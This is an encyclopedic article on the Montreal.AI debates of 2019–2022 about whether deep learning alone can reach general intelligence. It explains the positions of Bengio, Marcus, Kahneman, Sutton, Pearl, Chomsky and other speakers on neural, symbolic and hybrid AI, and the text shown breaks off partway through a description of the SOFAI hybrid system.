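# The Montreal.AI debates on deep learning, AGI and AI risk

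## The organisers and the dispute before 2019

The Montreal.AI debates were three public events on the future of artificial intelligence, held on 23 December in 2019, 2020 and 2022. Vincent Boucher, president of the organisation Montreal.AI, created the series. The two speakers at the first event were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist from New York University who had long argued that deep learning alone would not produce human-like intelligence. Marcus then joined Boucher as co-organiser and moderated the two later events, which were panels. The central question at all three was whether training neural networks is enough to reach general intelligence, or whether AI also needs the explicit rules and variables of older AI research.

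### Vincent Boucher and Montreal.AI

Most of the biographical detail about Boucher comes from his own websites, whose tone is promotional. According to one of them, *Vincent Boucher*, he was born in Québec City in 1973 and has a degree in theoretical physics and master's degrees in government policy analysis and aerospace engineering. He did management consulting for the Canadian Space Agency from 2000 to 2002 and founded Montreal.AI and its sister organisation Quebec.AI in 2003.

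He calls Montreal.AI a research company, but it has mostly advertised events, courses and consulting. Its list of activities, *MONTRÉAL.AI Events*, includes the debates alongside beginners' webinars, executive education, press dinners, an AI orchestra and an auction of AI art. Montreal.AI is separate from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio directed and where the 2019 debate took place.

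Few of Boucher's views are on record. In a recent profile, *Sovereign intelligence. Institutional command*, he calls public debate and AI literacy "part of the infrastructure of advanced AI governance", and writes that the future belongs to institutions that can "govern capability before capability governs them". He takes no side on deep learning in the profile. He founded and hosted the debate series, and moderated in 2019. In 2020 he opened the evening and handed over to Marcus, according to a ZDNet report that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted as *AI Debate 2*.

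Montreal.AI's events list and its 2022 programme, *AI DEBATE 3*, give these details:

| Date | Title | Format | Speakers | Scheduled length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2019 | The Best Way Forward for AI | Debate at Mila with a livestream; Boucher moderating | 2 | 2 hours |
| 23 December 2020 | Moving AI Forward: An Interdisciplinary Approach | Online, three panels; Marcus moderating | 16 | 3 hours |
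| 23 December 2022 | The AGI Debate | Online, five panels; Marcus moderating | 16 | 2.5 hours |

Both panel events overran. The 2020 event lasted four hours, according to Synced's *AI Debate* coverage, and the 2022 event lasted three and a half, according to Marcus in *An epic AI Debate*. The audience figures come from the organisers and are hard to compare. Montreal.AI counted 5,225 reservations for the 2019 debate, while Marcus later reported 30,000 viewers by the end of that night and 3,500 registrations for 2020.

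By the second event, the plan was to hold a debate every year. There was none in 2021, and there has been no sign of a fourth since 2022. Boucher's current press page, *Media command center for sovereign AI, public record, and institutional verification*, still lists three.

### Neural networks, symbols and hybrids

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data. A network consists of simple numerical units arranged in layers. The input units represent something like the pixels of an image, the output units represent the possible answers, and "hidden" layers lie in between. The word "deep" refers only to the number of hidden layers. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) described deep learning as essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns, a narrower view than some practitioners would accept.

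Engineers train a network to read handwritten digits by giving it many correctly labelled images, without writing a description of what each digit looks like. The back-propagation algorithm calculates how much each connection between the network's units contributed to the error, and the training procedure then adjusts the connections so that the network gives the right answer more often.

Symbol manipulation starts from explicit rules. If a shop gives ten per cent off everything, the rule is "price times 0.9", and a cashier can apply it to a price no customer has paid before, because the rule uses a variable, "price", rather than a list of past prices. Marcus made the same point with the equation x = y + 2 in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). Attaching y to a value such as 5 is "binding", adding the 2 is an "operation", and the result is correct for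 every y. Logic and ordinary computer programs both work this way.

Each method is bad at something the other does well. Marcus wrote in the essay that nobody would now build speech recognition out of hand-written rules, and nobody would build a web browser by training a network on logs of keystrokes and screen images. Hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems are appealing because they combine the two methods, typically using a neural network for perception and symbolic methods for reasoning.

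The speakers measured all this against the goal of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In his 2018 paper, Marcus took AGI to mean machines with "a human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems". For the 2022 event, *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate* (Stevenson, 2023) described it as a machine that integrates many reasoning capacities like those of humans. Neither definition provides a test for AGI, which makes it hard to declare a winner.

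### An argument from the 1960s

Researchers had disagreed about these methods for half a century before Boucher staged the debates. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the dispute to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 attack on early neural networks that helped bring on the first "AI winter", a collapse in funding. Symbolic AI contributed to a second winter nearly two decades later, partly because it relied on specialised computers that the personal computer made obsolete. Neural networks gained ground in the 1990s and came to dominate the field in the 2010s, as data and computing power grew.

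Cognitive scientists had a similar dispute about the human mind. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised how the neural networks of the day handled structure, such as one clause inside another. The same year Steven Pinker, who later taught Marcus at MIT, and Alan Prince discussed networks that had learned English past tenses and produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

Marcus's contribution began with a 1997 experiment, which he described again in the 2018 paper. A network had to learn the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The network received each number in binary, with one input unit per digit, and had to reproduce it on a matching row of output units. Marcus trained it only on even numbers. It then gave correct answers for some even numbers that were not in its training data, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number, returning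 14 for 15, for example.

Given 15 (1111 in binary), the network answered 14 (1110), getting only the last digit wrong. It had been trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit stayed off throughout training. Back-propagation changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the connections from that unit never changed, while the last output unit learned to stay off. Adding more hidden units or layers did not help.

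"Copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" fit the training data equally well, so one can fairly object that the network did nothing wrong. Marcus would answer that people settle on "copy" at once, and that infants do something similar. In an experiment he and colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-olds picked up abstract, rule-like patterns from two minutes of unlabelled examples and extended them to words they had never heard. On this view, the human preference for the general rule needs explaining, and Marcus explained it by arguing that the mind has machinery for variables.

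That claim allowed for some kinds of neural network. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus distinguished networks whose parts map onto variables and operations, and which therefore implement symbol manipulation in neuron-like hardware, from networks that try to do without such machinery. He argued only against the second kind. The distinction is sensible, since brains are made of neurons and can do algebra, but it makes the thesis hard to refute. If a neural network one day masters algebra, a defender can reply that it must have contained symbolic machinery, and someone would have to examine its internals to check.

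### Ten concerns about deep learning

By January 2018, when Marcus's *Deep Learning* paper appeared, neural networks had transformed speech recognition, image recognition and game playing, and companies were spending billions of dollars on people who could build them. Marcus listed ten concerns, three of which bear most directly on the later debates.

The first is deep learning's need for large amounts of data. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. After reading that definition once, a person can immediately say whether a friend has a schmister. Deep learning at the time could not learn an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

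Another issue was transfer, the use of what a system has learned in a slightly different situation. Google's AI company DeepMind had trained a network to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball, and a popular video credited it with realising that digging a tunnel through the wall was the best tactic. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen, which suggests that it had no general concept of a wall. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found a similar weakness in systems that answer questions about a text. When they added a distracting sentence to the test passages, the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

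The last of the three is about causation. Children's height and vocabulary rise together, and a network can easily learn that correlation. But nothing in the network represents that growing up causes both, or that making a child taller would not increase its vocabulary.

The other concerns range from the opacity of networks with millions of parameters to the difficulty of building dependable software with them. Marcus attributed many of the ten concerns to one weakness, which the odd-number problem also shows. Networks did well on cases close to their training data but failed on cases further from it. The missing ability is now called out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing correctly on cases that differ systematically from the training data.

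This evidence showed only that particular systems, mostly from the preceding few years, failed in particular ways. Marcus was careful about that limit and used the words "thus far" in the headings of nine of the ten concerns. Marcus also conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but did not estimate how far a much bigger but still finite training set could go, which left a large gap in the argument.

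Marcus proposed a moderate remedy. He wanted researchers to keep deep learning as one tool among many, combine it with symbolic systems, and borrow more from the psychology of human development. He worried that hype would bring another AI winter, and above all that researchers would get stuck improving a limited class of models. He wrote that apocalyptic worries about AI still seemed to belong to science fiction.

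### From Twitter to the stage

Bengio unintentionally intensified the quarrel in late November 2018. In an interview with Technology Review, he had called for work on the hard problems of AI instead of short-term, incremental advances. He did not want to abandon deep learning ("On the contrary, I want to build on it"), but he thought it had to be extended to reasoning, learning about causes, and exploring the world to gather information. Marcus shared the interview approvingly on Twitter, seeing it as a move towards his own position.

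Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and, like Bengio, a founder of deep learning, reacted angrily. The fullest account is Marcus's own, in Nautilus, so it gives only his side. According to Marcus, LeCun claimed that Marcus hated deep learning, that someone who did not develop algorithms had no right to criticise it, and that Marcus had discovered its merits only in the previous few days. Marcus rejected these claims and pointed to an earlier debate with LeCun at New York University, where he had praised LeCun's work on convolution. This design lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears in an image.

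The personal argument also involved a real disagreement about whether deep learning should replace symbol manipulation or work alongside it. In a 2015 article in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had called for new paradigms "to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions". Marcus wanted the two methods to coexist. He conceded to the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that nobody had proved formal limits on deep learning and that the technique was still changing, and based his case on observed failures. He could also point to work by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind on the counting game Fizz-Buzz, in which players replace multiples of 3 and of 5 with set words. A standard multilayer network could not solve the game because it did not capture the general rules, while a hybrid with explicit variables did far better.

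The dispute continued through 2019. In October of that year OpenAI presented a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, and the two camps disagreed about what had solved it. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* recounts that Marcus pointed out that a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had computed the moves, while deep learning controlled the hand. Others replied that with further training the robot could have learned the solution too. These claims could both be true. The case for hybrids depends heavily on whether the symbolic part is necessary or only convenient, which the demonstration did not establish.

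Bengio was a more promising opponent for Marcus than LeCun because he had already said publicly that current methods fell short. On 11 December 2019, he gave a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS on moving deep learning from fast intuition to slow, deliberate reasoning. Pressenza announced the Montreal event in *Debate. Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on the best way forward*, reporting that both men agreed the field might benefit from "an articulation of their agreements and disagreements" and that Boucher would moderate. They met at Mila on 23 December.

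## The 2019 debate between Bengio and Marcus

The debate lasted two hours. Each man gave a short presentation, then they talked to each other and took questions from the audience (Smith, 2020, *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*). The papers both men had listed on the event's web page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, explain their positions in more detail. Marcus's list went back to his experiments of the 1990s. Bengio's papers all dated from 2017 or later, and most were attempts to get neural networks to reason and learn causes.

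### Marcus's case for variables

Marcus's basic example was still the network that learns to copy even numbers and then fails on odd ones. He reworked it with four-digit binary numbers in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), a long paper he published two months after the debate:

| Stage | Input | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0010, 1000, 1010, 0100 | Correct copies |
| Test, last digit 0 | 1110, 1100, 0110 | Correct copies |
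| Test, last digit 1 | 0011 | 0010 |
| Test, last digit 1 | 1001 | 1000 |
| Test, last digit 1 | 1111 | 1110 |

This happens because of how back-propagation updates a network's connections. After each example, it changes the connection from input unit *i* to a unit *k* in the next layer by −η × δₖ × xᵢ, where η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, δₖ measures how much unit *k* contributed to the error, and xᵢ is the input digit, 0 or 1. The last input is 0 throughout training, so the change is always 0 and its connections keep their random starting values. Meanwhile, the last output learns to stay off. The 1s in the other three positions do not help, because each output unit has its own connections. More training on even numbers would only push the last output closer to 0.

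A network that used one set of connections for all four positions would learn to copy from the first three digits and would then copy the fourth as well. Marcus conceded that engineers could patch this problem in many ways. But someone has to decide in advance that the network should treat all digits alike, and he wanted AI researchers to think much harder about that kind of built-in knowledge. He also thought the failure was widespread. One recent system for learning arithmetic could correctly add as many as six 1s but failed with seven or more.

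Marcus's evidence that people are different was the 1999 infant study, which was on his reading list. The study used patterns such as ABB, as in "la ta ta", and tested the infants on strings made entirely of new syllables that did not overlap phonetically with the old ones. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the infants were responding to familiar sounds, because the old and new strings shared only the pattern of which syllables matched. Marcus concluded that the infants had something like variables, with A and B standing for any syllable, and cited later work that found the same ability in newborns. The experiment is good evidence for the ability but much weaker evidence for the mechanism, since a neural network of some unknown design might produce the same behaviour.

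Marcus did not think symbols were enough on their own either. Rules over variables extend to new cases automatically, but they don't explain how a system learns the rules. Deep learning was the best available method for learning from large amounts of data, so he wanted to combine it with symbols.

### Bengio's System 2 deep learning

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the labels System 1, for fast and intuitive thinking, and System 2, for slow and deliberate thinking. Twelve days before the debate, Bengio used them in the title of his NeurIPS talk, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He wanted neural networks to have System 2 abilities too, and two of the papers on his list show how.

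The older of them is *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017). A "prior" is an assumption that designers build into a learning system before it sees any data, and "consciousness" here means only attention, the ability to focus on a few things at a time. Bengio's prior is that useful statements about the world involve very few variables. He gave the example of a pile of blocks. Nobody can predict where every block will land, let alone every pixel in a video of the collapse, but it may be easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table.

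The design has four parts, each of them a neural network. The first takes in the current observation *s* and updates a large internal state *h*, which summarises everything the system currently represents:

hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

An attention mechanism then picks a handful of elements from *h* to form a much smaller "conscious state" *c*. It takes account of the previous conscious state and of some random noise *z*, which lets it explore different thoughts:

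cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

A conscious state can amount to a prediction, such as "the pile will fall off the table". A third network, the verifier, later compares that prediction with what happened and returns a score for how well they agree:

V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ)

The last network turns the conscious state into words *u*:

uₜ = U(cₜ, uₜ₋₁)

The 2017 paper contained no experiments, and Bengio pointed out a serious gap in it. If the attention mechanism is rewarded only for correct predictions, it will learn to pick things that are trivially easy to predict. He left open how it should learn to pick useful ones.

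In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), Goyal, Lamb, Bengio and colleagues built and tested a network divided into small modules. They started from the idea that most processes in the world run separately and only occasionally affect each other, like two balls that move independently until they collide. At each time step, the modules compete on how relevant the current input is to them, and only the few best matches become active. The active modules update themselves and then read a little information from the others. Inactive modules stay unchanged and serve as memory.

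Modules find information through a form of attention that also underlies today's language models:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each module has a query Q, which describes the input it needs. Every available item has a key K, which serves as a label, and a value V, which is its content. The formula scores how well each key matches the query, scales the scores by the key's length *d*, converts them to weights that sum to 1, and returns the values mixed in those proportions. If one key matches far better than the rest, the module receives that item's content. Goyal and colleagues compared this to variables in a programming language, because a module can process any item whose key fits, much as a function can take any suitable argument.

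The researchers tested the design on cases unlike the training data. In one task, the network had to remember a short sequence through a run of blank inputs and then reproduce it. When the run was lengthened from 50 blank steps in training to 200 in testing, the modular network still made no errors. A standard recurrent network, the LSTM, did badly, and a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, got somewhat worse. In another task, they trained networks on images of handwritten digits at 14 × 14 pixels and tested them at higher resolutions. At 19 × 19, the modular network's accuracy was 73% with four of its six modules active but only 43% with five, compared with 52% for the transformer. Both tasks were small and artificial, and the gains in the second depended heavily on the number of active modules, which the researchers had to choose.

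The papers show why Bengio expected to get reasoning without hand-built symbols. A conscious state, like a traditional fact or rule, is a precise statement about a few concepts, so reasoning would be a sequence of such states. Bengio wrote that this did not mean returning to symbolic knowledge representation, since learned states could keep the uncertainty and fine detail that a written rule leaves out. In an exchange after the debate, which Marcus quotes, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "the form of symbolic-like computation which humans may actually perform". He expected these systems to avoid the huge searches through possible inferences that slow down traditional symbolic reasoners, but to share some human limits, such as handling only a few levels of nesting.

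### Where they agreed

By this point Bengio and Marcus held similar positions. Both thought existing networks were weak outside their training distribution and wanted systems that could learn about causes. Marcus was sympathetic to Bengio's work on modules but doubted it would be enough. Smith reported that they had common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the history of the methods. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* called the conversation "remarkably civil".

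Bengio and Marcus disagreed about how much to build into a network. Bengio was happy to build in convolution, LeCun's design for image recognition, because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of adding much more. Marcus replied that evolution had built in much more, since more than 90% of human genes are active in the development of the brain. He said researchers should look for the most useful built-in knowledge instead of the smallest amount. This was probably the most productive disagreement of the evening, because researchers can test it by adding a particular piece of knowledge to a network and seeing whether it learns better.

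It was less clear whether Bengio had accepted symbols. In his 2020 paper, Marcus welcomed Bengio's talk of passing variables by name, a standard symbolic technique, as a sign that opposition to symbols was easing. An article in the magazine Noema went further and claimed that everyone in deep learning agrees human-like AI needs symbol manipulation. That is a fair description of Bengio's view if it refers to the ability to manipulate symbols and not to symbolic machinery. He thought AI needed that ability, but expected a neural network to learn it.

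### What counts as deep learning?

Bengio and Marcus continued the argument in writing over the holidays, and the titles on the debate's web page suggest that it turned to definitions and terminology. On 26 December Marcus published a post-mortem subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio responded the same day. Marcus replied on the 27th with "A research program is not a set of techniques", and Bengio posted a definition of deep learning. Marcus's last contribution, on 1 January 2020, had "terminology" in its title.

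Deep learning had several definitions. Marcus had described it in 2018 as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. LeCun defined it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions" in a November 2018 tweet, reproduced in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*. His definition covers any system that improves by small adjustments in the direction that reduces its error. Marcus recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange* that Bengio had given an even looser definition in the debate, saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based.

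The choice of definition matters for the claim that deep learning is not enough. If "deep learning" means the standard multilayer network of the copying example, the claim was already well supported in 2019, and Bengio largely agreed with it. On LeCun's definition, almost any system that learns would count, including Bengio's modules and some of the hybrids Marcus admired. A single generally intelligent machine trained in this way would then refute the claim, but repeated failures could never prove it, because someone could always propose another variant.

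Even a success might not settle the matter in practice, because "symbol manipulation" can also be defined broadly, as Marcus's 2001 distinction between kinds of network had already shown. If both terms were defined broadly, the same machine would support both men's positions.

Marcus saw the problem and proposed that researchers open up a successful network and check whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. It would be a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation if all of them did, and a defeat for symbol manipulation if none did. He deserves credit for naming a result that would count against him, but that result would be hard to get, because the network would have to contain nothing that resembles a variable. He also gave no standard for deciding when a part corresponds to one. In most real networks, probably only some of the parts would correspond.

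A better test would name the network, the training data and the task in advance. For example, the claim that a particular network, trained only on even numbers, will not copy odd ones is true, but it is far too narrow to sustain a two-hour debate about the future of AI.

### Marcus's four steps

*The Next Decade in AI* was Marcus's fullest answer to Bengio. Its goal was "robust artificial intelligence", meaning a system that applies what it knows as reliably and flexibly as an ordinary adult. Marcus considered this a more modest aim than AGI.

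The first step of the plan was to build hybrid architectures that combine learning with operations over variables. The second was to give them large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, starting from built-in frameworks for space, time and causality. A robot that knew a few general principles about containers and liquids, for example, could work out how to use a teapot with a hidden spout. The third step was to develop better tools for reasoning with such knowledge when information is incomplete.

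The last step was what psychologists call cognitive models, running internal records of who and what is in a situation and how it changes. Marcus illustrated the need for them with GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019. He told it that someone had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet picked them up, and asked where the clothes were. It answered "at my mom's house". Asked how many frogs were on a log if there were six, two left and three more joined, it answered seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but GPT-2 had not kept track of the clothes or the frogs.

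Marcus offered much less on how to build all this. His best example of rich reasoning was CYC, a project begun in 1984, whose developers spent thousands of person-years writing common sense in formal logic. It could draw subtle inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after engineers had translated the story into logic by hand. Marcus admitted that most people who knew CYC regarded it as a failure, and that his four steps might not be sufficient.

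Marcus also made a risky prediction in the paper, writing that waiting for reasoning and cognitive models to emerge from ever larger training sets "is like waiting for a miracle". Language models now do research-level mathematics, so GPT-2's trouble with the frogs is no longer evidence of what such models cannot do.

### From the debate to the "third wave"

According to *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), a small group had already been advocating neurosymbolic AI for more than 20 years. The debate gave them a well-known event to point to. The group included Artur d'Avila Garcez of City, University of London, and Luís Lamb of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. (Alex Lamb, who co-wrote the paper on modules, is a different person.)

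D'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave*, cited the debate in their first paragraph and named Boucher as its mediator. The title refers to a first wave of AI dominated by hand-written knowledge, a second dominated by learning from data, and a predicted third that combines the two. Their reference for the debate is Marcus's 2020 paper, which gives one debater's account, and they quote at length from his case for hybrids, including his summary of Bengio's proposals.

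They called the AAAI conference of February 2020 the turning point for their field, partly because Kahneman said there that System 2 involves manipulating symbols. Though they partly agreed with Marcus, they doubted that arguing about "symbols versus neurons" would achieve anything unless it led each side to learn the other's methods. They wanted researchers to ask how, and how efficiently, a system can compute and learn with symbols, inside or outside a neural network.

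That question affects how engineers build hybrid systems. In Logic Tensor Networks, for instance, violations of a logical statement count as part of the error that training reduces. In other hybrids, a network recognises objects and passes them to a separate reasoning program. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb thought the separate program might often be the better choice in practice, because exact reasoning is hard to do inside a network.

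They also discussed the computer scientist Henry Kautz's classification of neurosymbolic systems into six types. The first is ordinary deep learning that takes symbols, such as words, as input and produces them as output. They noted that some would consider it a stretch to call this neurosymbolic. Under this classification, a plain language model can count as neurosymbolic, just as a hybrid can count as deep learning under LeCun's definition.

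Popular accounts kept the simpler contrast. In *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), a programmer who blogs as gigasquid recalled Bengio arguing that deep learning could reach general AI "through its own paradigm" and Marcus arguing that it needed symbols as well. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, presented Bengio's System 2 networks and Marcus's hybrids as possible ways forward. The research paper *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) also cites Boucher's debate page. Neurosymbolic researchers later spoke at the series' own events, Lamb in 2020 and d'Avila Garcez in 2022.

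It is hard to say how much of the field's later growth came from the debate, but Marcus reported one sign that a public argument was useful. Afterwards, a young researcher at a prominent deep learning laboratory told him privately that they had wanted for two years to write about symbolic AI but had held back for fear of damaging their career.

### Proof checkers and agents

By 2026 the dispute over definitions had moved from what happens inside neural networks to the software around them. AI agents are language models that work through ordinary programs, which run code, search files and return the results. These programs consist of variables and explicit rules. In 2020 Marcus had already offered a basis for counting such programs as symbolic when he observed that people specify and run virtually all neural networks with symbolic tools.

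Taken that far, the argument is too broad. Every neural network has run on a conventional computer, so by that reasoning "deep learning alone" would never have existed and nobody could have been wrong about it. Marcus had a stronger example in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. The networks played measurably worse without the search.

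In a newer case, from mathematics, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). Lean is a proof checker, a program that works purely by manipulating symbols and accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

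A supporter of hybrids can say that this is the division of labour Marcus recommended, in which a neural network proposes ideas and a symbolic system checks them. A supporter of deep learning can answer that the network did the hard part by finding the arguments and writing the formal code, and that Lean only checked them. Human mathematicians also use Lean, and nobody concludes that their reasoning is incomplete without it.

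The deep learning reading seems to better explain where the ideas came from, while the hybrid reading seems to better explain why anyone can trust the results without checking each line. The manuscripts that came without proof code could help decide between the two. If they are about as reliable as the others, the checker was mainly a convenience. If they contain many more errors, that would support Marcus's view that reliable reasoning needs symbols. The comparison would need care, since the model could have used symbolic tools while it worked and left them out of the finished paper.

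## From architecture to scaling in the 2020 and 2022 panels

The speakers at the 2020 event had about three minutes each, and gigasquid, who watched it live, thought it was more a showcase of ideas than a debate. According to Synced, Marcus opened by recalling the 2019 question of whether "big data and deep learning alone" could lead to AGI, then asked the looser question of how to take AI to the next level. Most of the speakers on architecture wanted to add something to deep learning. The talks by Daniel Kahneman, Richard Sutton and Judea Pearl did not fit neatly on either side of the argument between Bengio and Marcus.

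### Kahneman, Sutton and Pearl in 2020

Bengio had organised his research programme around Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, but Kahneman was uneasy about the comparison. The organisers' page *AI DEBATE 3* lists his talk as "System 1 is not non-symbolic", and *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* quotes him as saying that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been".

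Kahneman distinguished the two systems by effort. System 1 covers things that happen to you, automatically and in parallel, while System 2 covers things you do, one after another, according to the blog post *Kahneman Himself Clarifies Thinking Systems 1 and 2*. His definition doesn't involve symbols. Understanding a sentence in your own language takes no effort, so it belongs to System 1, even though the sentence has a grammatical structure. Kahneman had already said at the AAAI conference that February that System 1 understands language, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb pointed out that this conflicted with Bengio's account.

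Kahneman's warning raised a problem for both sides. A hybrid that uses a neural network for fast thinking and logic for slow thinking may divide the two in the wrong place. Bengio's plan to add System 2 to existing networks assumed that they already had something like System 1, but human System 1 includes a model of the world. Still, a machine can work well even if the psychological theory behind it is wrong, so the warning was mostly about the labels.

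Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who worked at DeepMind, thought the argument over networks and symbols was about the wrong level. He drew on the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one should understand an information-processing system at three levels: its physical hardware, its methods, and the goal of its computation. For a pocket calculator, these are the chip, the procedure for carrying digits, and addition. Sutton said the argument was about methods, "as if we understood already what it is we are trying to do". VentureBeat reported that he called reinforcement learning "the first computational theory of intelligence" because it specifies a goal.

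In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward *r* after each step, and learns to make the expected total as large as possible:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sutton said the agent has to compute a policy, which chooses actions; a value function, which estimates future reward; and a generative model, which predicts what will happen next. Engineers could build any of these from neural networks, rules, or both, so the theory is neutral between Bengio and Marcus. But Sutton allowed the reward to be arbitrary. Even a thermostat maximises a reward of a kind, and the theory does not explain which rewards would lead to general intelligence. Sutton accepted that other theories might be worth exploring.

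In *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning*, an edited script of his talk, Judea Pearl (2020) distinguished three kinds of question. A doctor can ask how likely patients who took a drug are to recover, what would happen if everyone took it, and whether a particular patient would have recovered without it. Pearl proposed that a system has "deep understanding" if it can answer all three.

A small invented example shows why data alone cannot answer the second. Suppose that 100 people have a mild illness and 100 a severe one, and that 90% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones recover, whether or not they take the drug. If 80 of the mild patients take it but only 20 of the severe ones do, 78% of those who took it recover, against 42% of the rest. The drug looks excellent and does nothing. Averaging over severity *s* corrects the mistake:

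P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(recovery | drug, s) × P(s) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6

Here "do" means giving the drug to everyone, and the same calculation for giving it to nobody also comes to 0.6. But the correction is right only if the severity came before the drug. If doctors gave out the drug at random and it made the illness milder, the same figures would mean that it raised recovery from 42% to 78%. The table of patients doesn't show which came first, so someone has to know that from another source.

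Pearl therefore wanted a hybrid of data and knowledge, including common sense, concepts passed on by culture, and the innate templates that help toddlers make sense of their toys. This differs from Marcus's hybrid because a neural network could in principle hold such knowledge. Later language models were trained on text full of causal knowledge that people had already worked out. In *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, Pearl accepted that the models learn from it, called their output a "salad of rumors", and maintained that learning from text was different from learning causes from data alone. He seems right, but because the models can learn causal knowledge from text, his 2020 argument is a weaker guide to what they can do.

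### The objections to scaling

At the same event Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that "making the tallest building in the world taller" would produce common sense. OpenAI's newest model was then GPT-3, and she said that GPT-4, -5 or -6 might not be enough. Scaling had become the main dispute by the 2022 debate, where several speakers argued about whether to continue it or change the method. ChatGPT had then been public for just over three weeks.

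Supporters of scaling could cite a January 2020 finding by OpenAI researchers that language models got smoothly better at predicting the next word with more parameters, data and computing power. Nobody had shown that reasoning and common sense would improve as smoothly.

The linguist Noam Chomsky spoke first and made the most sweeping objection. He said that deep learning systems do not distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. An impossible language might form questions by reversing the order of all the words in a sentence, which no known human language does. VentureBeat reported his view that improving the systems makes this failure worse, because they also get better at impossible languages. This is an objection to using language models to explain the human mind. It has little bearing on their usefulness for other work, which Chomsky accepted.

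Chomsky's claim was also empirical, and he gave little evidence for it. Within days, a post on the blog New Savanna, also titled *AI DEBATE 3*, asked whether anyone knew that these systems could learn any language at all. Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models on English and on versions of English with unnatural rules or word orders. The models had more trouble with the altered versions, which counts against the strong form of Chomsky's claim.

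Marcus named four abilities that deep learning still lacked, later listing them as reasoning, abstraction, compositionality and factuality. Compositionality means building the meaning of a whole from its parts, so that "the dog bit the man" differs from "the man bit the dog". Factuality means keeping to what is true. Speakers showed language models failing to sort sentences by length, making serious mistakes on simple logic problems, and contradicting themselves. As in 2018, these were failures of particular systems and did not by themselves show that larger ones would fail too.

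Dileep George, a researcher at DeepMind, offered an analogy rather than an argument. For years airships seemed to be ahead of aeroplanes, and their builders could improve them by making them bigger and adding power. George's later essay *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI* (2023) points out that the Hindenburg disaster happened in 1937, more than thirty years after the first powered aeroplane flight. A method can therefore produce large, impressive machines and still eventually lose. The warning is fair, but aeroplanes also got bigger and more powerful, so growth alone doesn't show which of the two a language model resembles.

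Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, asked why researchers had settled on this method. Back-propagation and convolution succeeded only after decades, when graphics chips happened to suit them. Researchers then designed increasingly specialised chips for neural networks, which made other ideas harder to try. Hooker also objected to the expense of getting networks to memorise the "long tail", the huge number of rare cases. On this account, scaling has succeeded partly because everyone invested in it.

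### How a hybrid would work

Several speakers proposed hybrid systems. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, wanted learned models to generate hypotheses, an explicit store of knowledge to rank them, and a reasoning program to work through the best ones. This design was attractive because such a system could explain its conclusions.

Francesca Rossi of IBM presented SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI". Imagine that it has to steer a robot across a grid with some forbidden squares:

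1. A fast solver, trained on earlier journeys, proposes a route.
2. A "metacognitive" module decides whether the fast solver can handle the case.
3. If the grid is too unfamiliar, the module passes it to a slow solver, which uses more symbolic methods and needs more computing power.
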